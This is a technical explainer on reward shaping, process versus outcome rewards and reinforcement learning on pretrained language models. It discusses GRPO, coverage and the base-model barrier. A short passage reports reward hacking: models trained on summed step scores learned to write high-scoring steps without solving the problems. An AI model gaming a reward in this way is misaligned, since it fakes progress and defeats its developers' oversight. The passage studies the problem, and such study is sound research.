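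This works only because the agent updates its estimates after every press. An episode's total reward is still 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it jams, because jamming takes back all the extra reward. The potential therefore gives no systematic guidance to REINFORCE, which credits each press with all the reward that follows. For the same reason, the effective horizon stays at about 50. It drops to 1 only if the agent can keep its reward for correct presses after jamming the lock. That reward is not potential-based, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, although on the lock it does.

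Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at Φ. The designer could therefore have given the lock agent the same help by setting its initial estimate at each position to the number of correct presses so far. Unlike the initial estimates Koenig and Simmons used, these contain information about the goal.

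Keeping the optimal policy unchanged doesn't guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit depends on the agent's initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can change it. With γ = 0.99 and the potential above, a correct first press earns 0.99. If the designer adds 100 to the potential of every position, the same press earns −0.01, and an agent whose estimates start at zero will at first avoid it. More generally, a terrible potential can waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

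### Ruling out most of the environment

Even directed exploration has to visit every state at least once in the worst case. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) suggest that this is why practitioners prefer shaped rewards to exploration bonuses, and they calculate how much a good hint can reduce exploration. Their agent starts with a rough estimate Ṽ of the best value function V\*, which satisfies V\*(s) ≤ β · Ṽ(s) for some factor β. The agent makes its exploration bonuses proportional to Ṽ, so it spends less effort on unpromising states, and it caps its own value estimate for each state at β · Ṽ(s).

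If β = 2 and a state has Ṽ = 0.1, nothing beyond that state is worth more than 0.2. An agent that already has a route worth 0.5 can therefore ignore the state and any others reachable only through it. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle. Without a value estimate, it has to search both halves, but a good estimate lets it ignore the half without the goal. They prove that the main part of the regret, which grows with the square root of the number of episodes, depends only on the states that the estimate fails to rule out. The regret from ruling out the other states grows only logarithmically.

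How much a hint helps depends on how much it rules out. In the tree with three actions and 50 steps, a hint that correctly rules out one action at every step still leaves 2^50 paths, or about 10^15. A hint that correctly rules out two actions at every step leaves only one path, which is the solution.

In work closer to applications, Gupta and colleagues write that potential-based rewards are rarely used, and that designers carefully construct rewards that may change the optimal policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* says much the same about robotics. Both conflict with the claim in Brown University's slides that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. The benchmarking experiments taught a humanoid robot to run, and potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, though they were less sensitive to scaling. One likely reason for the small speedup, based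 on the lock example, is that potentials help least when an algorithm learns from long stretches of reward at once.

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, is the best-known example of a system trained with a hand-built reward. A game takes about 20,000 decisions and is won or lost only at the end, so the designers also rewarded the agents for things such as gold, experience, kills and destroyed buildings, using weights they chose themselves. They subtracted each team's rewards from the other's because two copies of the program playing each other might otherwise have found ways to collect rewards together, such as gathering gold without fighting.

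### One total or a reward for every step

A task's rewards can be informative without added hints if the agent sees them separately. With *process rewards* it sees what each step earned, while with an *outcome reward* it sees only the total. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a two-step problem where seeing the rewards separately makes an exponential difference.

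The agent has to find a hidden direction v in a space with d dimensions. It chooses a direction a from a long list, and the dot product ⟨a, v⟩ measures how close its choice is. The average rewards are

- (1 + ⟨a, v⟩)/3 at the first step, plus a small bonus if a is exactly v
- (1 − ⟨a, v⟩)/3 at the second step, whatever the agent does there.

If ⟨a, v⟩ is 0, the average reward is 1/3 at each of the two steps. If it is 0.5, the averages are 1/2 and 1/6. The total is 2/3 in both cases, because a better guess raises the first reward by as much as it lowers the second. An agent that sees only the total therefore can't tell whether it is getting closer and has to try the directions one by one. If it sees the reward for each step, it can estimate ⟨a, v⟩ for a few well-chosen directions and work out v from them.

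Chen and colleagues prove that the number of episodes the agent needs grows exponentially with d under outcome rewards, but is only about d²/ε² under process rewards. For d = 200, their construction allows a list of about 4 × 10^17 directions. With process rewards and ε = 0.1, the agent needs around 4 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This example depends on two rewards that cancel exactly. Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from outcome rewards requires only about H times as many episodes as learning from process rewards when the environment has low coverability and the agent's function classes meet the completeness condition. This result doesn't apply to the two-step problem, where every direction on the list leads to its own state and coverability is therefore as large as the list.

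For learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, find that the two kinds of reward are again comparable. Their method resembles working out the prices of individual goods from many shopping receipts that show only the total. The learner looks for a reward function whose values add up to the recorded total in each episode. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any ordinary algorithm on the completed data. The error this adds is at most on the order of

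H^(3/2) · √(C · log N / n),

where n is the number of episodes and N is the number of candidate reward functions. C is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration visits a state-action pair more often than the data do.

Jia and colleagues prove that it is enough for the data to cover the individual choices in a task. Researchers had expected a much worse result because they thought the data would have to cover whole episodes. For example, if a task has 50 unrelated three-way choices and the data was collected by choosing at random, each option is picked a third of the time, so C is only 3, even though any complete set of choices appears with probability 3^−50.

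The result assumes that someone has already explored. If the recorded episodes came from random presses on the lock, practically none would include the last position, and C would be about 3^50. No way of dividing up the totals could help, because they would all be zero.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the *advantage* of any policy, Q(s, a) − V(s), can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best, whereas using the policy's Q-function can lead to a worse policy. The cancellation above explains the result for the advantage. If the potential is V, the policy's value function, then the shaped reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s), and its average over next states is the advantage. People often build process rewards for language models from estimates of this kind.

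### What the help costs

Demonstrations require someone who can already do the task at least some of the time, and shaped rewards require someone who knows what progress looks like. Klassen notes that the best potential is V\*, which makes learning easy, but a designer who knew V\* would already have solved the task. For a problem that nobody has solved, there are no complete demonstrations, and any measure of progress is partly a guess.

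Demonstrations can also narrow what the agent tries. Suppose a second code for the lock gives twice the reward of the one the guide knows. The agent soon learns the guide's code and can then practise without the guide, but finding the better code by random pressing is just as hard as before. Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can inherit the guide's biases. A guide that stands still in a maze could make learning slower than it would be with random exploration.

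Badly designed step rewards can still lead to the kind of behaviour that Randløv and Alstrøm saw. In 2025, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained language models to maximise the sum of the scores another model gave their reasoning steps. The models learned to produce steps that scored well without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum worked much better.

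An agent that has to infer the reward for each step from totals can also mislead itself. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the first of two steps always pays 0.20, and the second pays 0.20 for one action and 0.19 for the other. While the agent takes the worse action, it sees only totals of 0.39. These totals fit a false reward function that gives nothing for the first step, 0.38 for the better action and 0.39 for the worse one. An agent that plans with this function keeps taking the worse action, so it never sees the total of 0.40 that would prove the function wrong. It loses only 0.01 per episode, but more training of the same kind won't correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues avoid this by having the agent choose its reward function and value estimates together, favoring combinations whose predicted return is high.

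## Why does reinforcement learning on language models depend on pretraining?

Reinforcement learning on language models starts from a *base model* that has already learned to imitate an enormous amount of human text, so the training doesn't rely on reward alone. A model that chose its words at random would practically never write an answer worth rewarding.

### The odds of a 20-token answer

When a language model writes an answer, each token is an action and the whole answer is an episode, so the horizon H is the length of the answer. Suppose a question has a single correct answer of 20 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the model receives a reward of 1 for writing that answer and 0 otherwise. A model that chooses every token uniformly at random succeeds about once in 10^94 attempts. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 succeeds about once in a million attempts,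 and one that gives it 0.9 succeeds about once in eight.

The model with a 0.5 chance of choosing each token correctly needs about 10^88 times fewer attempts than the random model. Longer answers require higher accuracy per token. A model with a 0.9 chance per token would almost never get a 200-token answer right, but one with a 0.99 chance would succeed about once in seven attempts.

Real questions usually have many acceptable answers, since people can word the same solution in different ways. Training depends on the total probability of these answers, which is the chance p that a sampled answer earns the reward.

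### Groups in which every answer fails

Many developers train language models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO usually trains a second network, about as large as the language model, to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same question and uses their average reward. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

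(r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and the update makes every token in that answer more or less likely in proportion to this number. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers get about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about the question. The same happens if all eight are correct.

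If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the probability that a group of G answers is useless, because all are correct or all are wrong, is p^G + (1 − p)^G. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. At that size, a model that succeeds once in eight attempts gets every answer wrong in about one group in 5,000. For a model that succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 16,000 contains a correct answer.

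The hard part is getting the first correct answer, because even one in a group produces a large update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a group's update scales with the standard deviation of its rewards, which is √(k(G − k))/G if k of its G answers are correct. For a group of eight, this is 0 with no correct answers, 0.33 with one, and 0.5, the maximum, with four.

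Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters on school maths problems, sampling answers to each problem in groups of four. A group gives no learning signal when its answers are all wrong or all right. In one training run, 55% of groups were all wrong and another 14.5% were all right. Over seven runs, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4% on average. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%.

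They also tried a fixed scale, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so that a failed group still changes the model. This raised accuracy to 73.8% with groups of four. They prove that updates from failed groups increase, on average, the chance that at least one of G answers succeeds. But these updates are proportional to the slope of p, which for a single logistic parameter is about a millionth when the model succeeds once in a million attempts. Penalising failures therefore helps mainly when the model already succeeds sometimes. Nie and colleagues report the largest gains for moderately weak models above a minimum level of ability.

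Other remedies change which questions the model trains on. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and samples new questions until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this drops the hardest questions from training, and samples more answers to them instead. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so this works only if p isn't too small. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a reference solution to complete. This is the same trick as starting an agent near the end of the lock, and it requires somebody to have solved the problem already.

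### Few rewards, but many samples

Waiting for a language model to produce a correct answer by chance is undirected exploration. Foster and colleagues prove that a better exploration algorithm can reduce the number of reward evaluations needed, but not the running time.

They look for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from the base model. They measure the distance by the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_base(y | x)) over prompts x and answers y that policy π writes. Let π* be the policy with the highest average reward minus β times this divergence. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any answer:

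C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

A low coefficient is good. Suppose the base model gives the only correct answer with probability p, equal to one in a million, and that answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.05, π* gives the correct answer 99.8% of the time, and C_cov is about 1/p, or a million. With β = 0.1, the stronger penalty means π* gives it only 2% of the time, and C_cov is about 22,000. For rewards between 0 and 1, the coefficient can't exceed e^(1/β).

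The theorems apply to *linear softmax policies*. Each answer has d features φ(x, y), and training adjusts only their weights θ:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β)

Foster and colleagues assume that π* has this form. They also assume that the algorithm can't search the huge space of answers directly and has to call a *sampling oracle*, which returns a random answer together with its features. A weak oracle samples only from the base model, while a strong one samples from any π_θ the algorithm chooses. They use the number of calls as a proxy for running time.

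In this setting, the number of rewards an algorithm needs doesn't have to depend on coverage. An earlier method, XPO, gets within ε of the best policy after about d²/ε² rewards, because the rewards only have to determine d weights. However, the number of oracle calls depends on coverage. Even with the strong oracle, if d is at least 1/β³, any algorithm that doesn't test a large share of all possible answers needs at least on the order of min(C_cov, e^(1/(2β))) calls in its worst case.

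The proof uses a problem with one good answer, which is unknown to the algorithm and which the base model rarely gives. The algorithm can sample from the base model until that answer appears, which takes about C_cov calls, or it can search for weights that make the answer likely. Only weights that point almost exactly in the right direction make it likely, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d.

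*SpannerSampling*, the algorithm Foster and colleagues propose, comes close to this limit with only the weak oracle:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model and compares their features. It asks for rewards only if the difference between the two answers points in a direction that earlier pairs didn't cover. The number of such pairs is polynomial in d, no matter how many pairs it draws.
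2. It fits a reward estimate to the scored pairs. It then draws more answers from the base model and keeps each one with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. For answers whose estimate is too uncertain, it sets the estimate to zero.
3. It asks for the rewards of the answers it kept, updates the estimate and repeats step 2.

Keeping one answer takes about C_cov samples, so coverage affects the number of samples but not the number of rewards. Both numbers are still very large because of the other factors. For d = 100 and β = ε = 0.05, the formulas give about 4 million rewards and 6 × 10^15 × C_cov samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result establishes how the number of samples depends on coverage, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

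The extra filtering in step 2 is essential. Foster and colleagues prove that, if 3-SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, no algorithm that explores only by sampling from linear softmax policies can both run fast and use few reward queries. This limit applies to methods such as XPO, which add an exploration bonus to the training objective and then sample from the resulting policy.

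### Why imitation gives good coverage

Pretraining doesn't aim for coverage. It minimises *cross-entropy*, the average of −log(probability) that the model assigns to the next token in its training text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why coverage improves anyway. They define the *coverage profile* as

Cov_N = P(π_data(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N),

where the answer y comes from the distribution behind the training data. It is the share of answers to which the model gives at least N times too little probability, so again lower is better. If Cov_1000 is 2%, the model gives 98% of answers more than a thousandth of the probability they have in the data.

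They prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. They don't prove the same for reinforcement learning, and say that the minimal conditions for it to succeed are unclear.

Cross-entropy is a poor guide to coverage when answers are long. Some of it is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest, summed over an answer, is the KL divergence between the data and the model. Suppose a model matches the data perfectly except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each token of the answer half the correct probability. If answers have 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence is 693 on that prompt and 0.069 on average over all prompts. With 10,000 tokens, the average rises to 0.69, but the share of badly covered answers is still 0.01%.

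In general, Cov_N is at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e). For this bound to guarantee that no more than 1% of answers are badly covered, N would have to be about 2,800 for the shorter answers and 3 × 10^30 for the longer ones. The bound is correct, but it makes an almost perfect model look useless for long answers.

Chen and colleagues show that this gap is common. For some simple models trained on n examples, the KL divergence is at least on the order of H/n, where H is the length of the answers. Their bound on the coverage profile for models with d features is about d/n and depends only logarithmically on H.

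The reason is the logarithm in the training objective. Pretraining favours the model that gives the training text the highest total log probability. Every example to which a model gives N times too little probability lowers its total by log N compared with the true distribution. A model with many such examples therefore scores lower than one that covers them, and the larger N is, the fewer such examples a model can have and still be favoured. The proof only requires a count of badly covered examples, rather than an average of their log ratios, which a few long answers can inflate.

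In experiments on a graph problem, the KL divergence grew in proportion to answer length while the coverage profile stayed about the same. In some training runs, coverage got worse while the KL divergence was still improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy isn't always the best one to sample from. The main theorem assumes that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can make coverage depend on length again, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence.

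This applies only to answers like those in the training text. If the text contains no good answers to some kind of question, the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to cover good ones.

### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) calculates how much reinforcement learning can add to a given base model. It assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct answer and that training changes only the weights on fixed features. It also assumes that some set of weights scores the correct next token at least a margin γ above every other token whenever the answer so far is correct.

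If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a version of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Reinforcement learning is therefore practical from a starting success rate of one in a thousand but not from one in 10^94.

Most base models do well on some prompts and badly on others. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe this with the *likelihood quantile* Q(ε), the success rate that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The algorithm needs about (1/Q(ε) + 1/ε)/γ² queries to bring the average error down to ε.

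Suppose the base model succeeds once in 100 attempts on 90% of prompts and is no better than random on the rest. The answers have 20 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000, and γ is 0.04. Reaching an average error of 20% takes about 66,000 queries, since the algorithm can ignore the prompts where the model is no better than random. Reaching 5% requires solving some of those prompts too, which takes about 6 × 10^96 queries. In general, this larger number is on the order of A^H for vocabulary size A and answer length H. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case every algorithm limited to outcome rewards faces this jump, which they call the base model barrier.

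Better pretraining removes the barrier only by making reinforcement learning unnecessary. In the worst case, any pretraining method needs about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples before Q(ε) rises above the level of random guessing. With slightly more examples, supervised training alone reduces the error to about ε.

Process rewards avoid the exponential cost. If the model learns after each token whether the answer is correct so far, it can find the tokens one at a time, as on the lock with a reward for every correct press. For the 20-token answer, the average number of checks before the model has found it once is:

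| Chance of each correct token | Answers to check, one reward per answer | Tokens to check, one reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 10^94 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 40 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 22 |

The worst-case number of queries falls from the order of A^H to A × H, again divided by γ². The base model now only needs a reasonable chance of continuing a correct beginning, which is much easier than writing the whole answer. In a small simulation with 128-token answers, the base model's chance of success was below 10^−12 for 4 of 32 kinds of prompt. Outcome rewards left the success rates on these prompts at zero, while process rewards raised them.

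The theorem assumes that the process rewards are always accurate. A checker that can identify every correct token of a unique answer has enough information to produce that answer, so its rewards amount to a demonstration given one token at a time. In practice, a second model usually scores the steps, and it can make mistakes.

### When outcome rewards are enough

The exponential bound is for the worst case, and some problems have structure that lets a model learn long answers from outcome rewards. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any single next token. If the base model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, this factor is at most 2, while the factor for a whole 20-token answer can be about a million. Their algorithm receives rewards only for whole answers, but its running time is polynomial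 in the token-level coefficient. It saves informative partial answers and returns to them to try different continuations.

The condition is that π* is a linear softmax policy at every token. In effect, the features must already contain enough information to predict how promising each partial answer is. A model with such features can approximate the information that a process reward would provide.

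Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study models that already have the necessary skills and must learn which one to use at each step, as in long addition. Training makes a skill more likely at a given step if using it there raises the chance of a correct final answer, and less likely if using it lowers that chance. If the correct skills have a clear enough advantage throughout, the model learns the whole chain in a number of updates that grows with the square of the chain's length. Without that advantage, the model can take exponentially long to learn or settle on a method that only sometimes gets the right answer.

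The ratio depends on the base model as well as the problem. If the model usually makes a mistake in later steps, getting an early step right barely improves the result. This resembles the effective horizon, with the base model in place of random play. Barzilai and colleagues train only on correct answers and keep sampling until they have enough, so their count of updates leaves out the failed attempts, which are the main extra computation a weak base model requires.

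### Losing coverage during training

Even a good starting model isn't always enough, because later answers are sampled from the updated model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a model trained with REINFORCE can lose its initial coverage while its average reward is rising.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives the best answer, worth 1, with probability 0.1, and a decent answer, worth 0.9, with probability 0.5. The other 40% is spread over thousands of worthless answers, so the average reward is 0.55. For a softmax policy with one parameter per answer, the slope is again the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Each parameter changes by the step size times its slope, which is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 for the decent one. Because the probabilities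 must add up to 1, the decent answer's larger gain lowers the probability of the best answer.

In the problem Huang and colleagues construct, the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. During training, that answer's probability becomes exponentially small in 1/√ε, where ε is the allowed error, and recovering takes exponentially many updates. If the unknown constant in the exponent were 1, an allowed error of 0.0025 would mean a probability of about one in 500 million. This drop happens even with exact gradients, so sampling more answers per update wouldn't prevent it.

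The construction relies on partial credit. With one prompt and rewards of only 0 or 1, the average reward equals the chance of a correct answer, so one can't fall while the other rises.

A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve much is also too weak to keep the best answer likely. Huang and colleagues recommend a strong penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model, and replacing that version regularly. Each round changes the model only a little, but many rounds can take it far from where it started. They prove that, for linear softmax policies, the total number of samples and updates needed with this method depends on the base model's coverage. *DeepSeekMath* had already described a version of GRPO that replaces the reference model in this way.

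### From fixed features to real networks

Most of the guarantees for learning algorithms in this section assume that the base model's features are frozen. This is like training only the last layer of a network, whereas developers usually adjust weights in many layers. Barzilai and colleagues defend the simplification by pointing out that if a large pretrained network changes only slightly during fine-tuning, its output is approximately a weighted sum of fixed features. The approximation probably gets worse in long training runs, where the network may change a lot.

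Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's lower bound depends less on frozen features, because it applies to every learner that gets the same rewards, including one that retrains the whole network. Its main limitation is that it describes a worst case, in which the answers a model has already learned reveal almost nothing about the ones it still gets wrong. Real problems often share methods, so training on easier problems first may make the hard ones learnable. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* cites a controlled study in which reinforcement learning worked best on problems at the "edge of competence", which the model had neither mastered nor found impossible.

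Assuming that only one response is correct also overstates the barrier in many cases. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of the final answer alone, since a model can reach the same number through many chains of reasoning. A model might have almost no chance of reproducing a particular proof but a fair chance of finding some valid one.

The theorems should predict results more accurately when a task has no easier version and only one acceptable answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports one such test, in which a model that almost never produced the target text failed to learn it from a sparse reward.

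## Can reinforcement learning teach a language model what pretraining did not?

Reinforcement learning makes language models much better at maths and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches them anything new or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. In the second case, the base model would limit what further training could achieve, however much of it was done.

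### Reasoning without demonstrations

Developers often fine-tune a base model on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped this step when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They applied GRPO directly to a base model, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

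On AIME 2024, a difficult American school maths competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had rewarded these habits directly.

The base model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning, so the training was not reward-only. Rewards were also easy to find. If the base model had a 15.6% chance of answering each question correctly, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer. Over 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, the model generated about 5.3 million answers.

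The same team had first tried smaller base models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. But size was not the only factor, since Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%.

The team also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. A base model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning. A model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, scored 72.6%.

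### Success within k attempts

Higher accuracy could mean a model has learned new methods, or that it now uses its old ones more consistently. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tries to distinguish the two using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on each of ten questions. Training raises this to 90% on six of them and lowers it to almost zero on the other four. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 54%. But with 18 attempts per question, the base model solves slightly more than six questions on average and overtakes the trained model. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves all ten.

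Yue and colleagues tested models on maths, programming and questions about images, mostly using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but their base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

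Training can make a model worse at questions it has never solved, even though a group of failed answers produces no update. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) offer an explanation in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They counted how many training questions a model had solved at least once during training, and compared this with how many the base model solved when they drew the same number of answers from it. The model in training was ahead at first but eventually fell behind. As it settled on a few answers to the questions it could solve, it also gave fewer different answers to the questions it could not.

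Pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability, partly because a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions. On AIME, it had one for five of the six clear cases. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

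The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, is harder to justify. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts, but they argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic numbers. Their result therefore describes what a base model can do within a certain number of attempts, and a different limit could give a different answer.

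They also make the stronger claim that the base model could already produce all the reasoning the trained model uses. Part of their evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more typical of the base model's own answers. But because perplexity is an average, it can stay low even when a few decisive steps are very unlikely. If the base model gives ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1% each, those tokens make the answer 10^20 times less likely but raise its perplexity by only about 5%.

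Researchers disagree even about some of the same models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to many open base models, concluded that the improvement was genuine and "not merely reranking". Yue and colleagues tested models from this project on maths and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their base models, but it tested only up to 16 attempts, which may be too few for the base models to catch up.

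### Longer training and unfamiliar puzzles

If a base model overtakes its trained version when both get more attempts, this particular training narrowed what the model does. Longer or different training might still widen it. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer, on a wide variety of tasks. They penalized it for moving away from a reference model, which they regularly replaced with a newer version. The trained model beat the starting model across a wide range of k, the number of attempts allowed per task, including on tasks where the starting model failed however many attempts it had.

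That starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the comparison is not with pretraining alone. More training also did not always help. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a sharp drop in programming scores when one run continued with the same settings. The researchers dealt with it by resetting the reference model and the optimiser. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance sometimes got worse. The company's next method, BroRL, sampled many more answers per question, and the share of questions that passed its filter for useful training data rose from 41% to 62%.

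In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn a kind of problem it had probably never seen. They used Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, and invented a programming language for describing the factories. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

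GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no program passing them all. Sun and colleagues used this partial reward as a warm-up, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs did. Then the success rate jumped, and the model eventually solved essentially the whole family of problems.

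The model had clearly gained a useful ability, but its original chance of success may have been above zero. Before training, it had failed all of its roughly 12,800 attempts at the 100 test puzzles. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average would also fail that many times in a row more than a quarter of the time. During the long plateau, the model wrote about 346,000 programs, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have given it several hundred correct ones to learn from.

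In separate tests, Sun and colleagues asked models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models that had practised with rotating containers and rotating objects separately could often handle both together. They did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a starting position from which the motion repeats.

Results conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem. When the examples used for fine-tuning included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When they included only single problems, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part. The paper cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach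 a model to combine skills.

A stronger model can also provide the missing step. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of a model's ability, adds a teacher's guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised pass@1 and pass@256 for three model families. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, as it does in distillation.

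### Raising and lowering the starting chance

In these experiments, nobody had deliberately set the base models' starting chances of success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes a more controlled test, in which models had to produce a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. The researchers raised a model's chance of producing it by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of 20% this quotation and 80% others. They lowered the chance by training the model to avoid the quotation. They then rewarded each version only for producing the exact text.

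| Model (parameters) | Unchanged: before | After | Raised: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2 (7 billion) | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2 (1.5 billion) | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The models whose chance of producing the quotation had been lowered by the researchers all stayed at zero. The model that started near 3.5% showed no visible progress for about 40 steps, then learned the quotation. The one that started near 0.5% reached only 10%, which the paper counts as a failure. These are different models of different sizes, so comparing them doesn't give an exact threshold. But the same small model learned easily once its starting chance was 14%, while the largest model failed when it started at zero.

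But the starting chance of success does not fully explain how much a model learns. The researchers also trained a model on a single AIME problem, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model started with a 3.9% chance of giving the right answer, 117, slightly higher than the 3.5% in the quotation test. Training with a reward only for the final answer raised its chance to just 10.2%.

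More detailed rewards made a large difference. For the quotation, the researchers gave texts a higher reward the fewer edits they needed to match the target, and the model that had started near 0.5% reached almost 50%. For the maths problem, another model gave partial credit for five key steps towards the known solution. The success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, and some of the solutions differed from the one used for fine-tuning.

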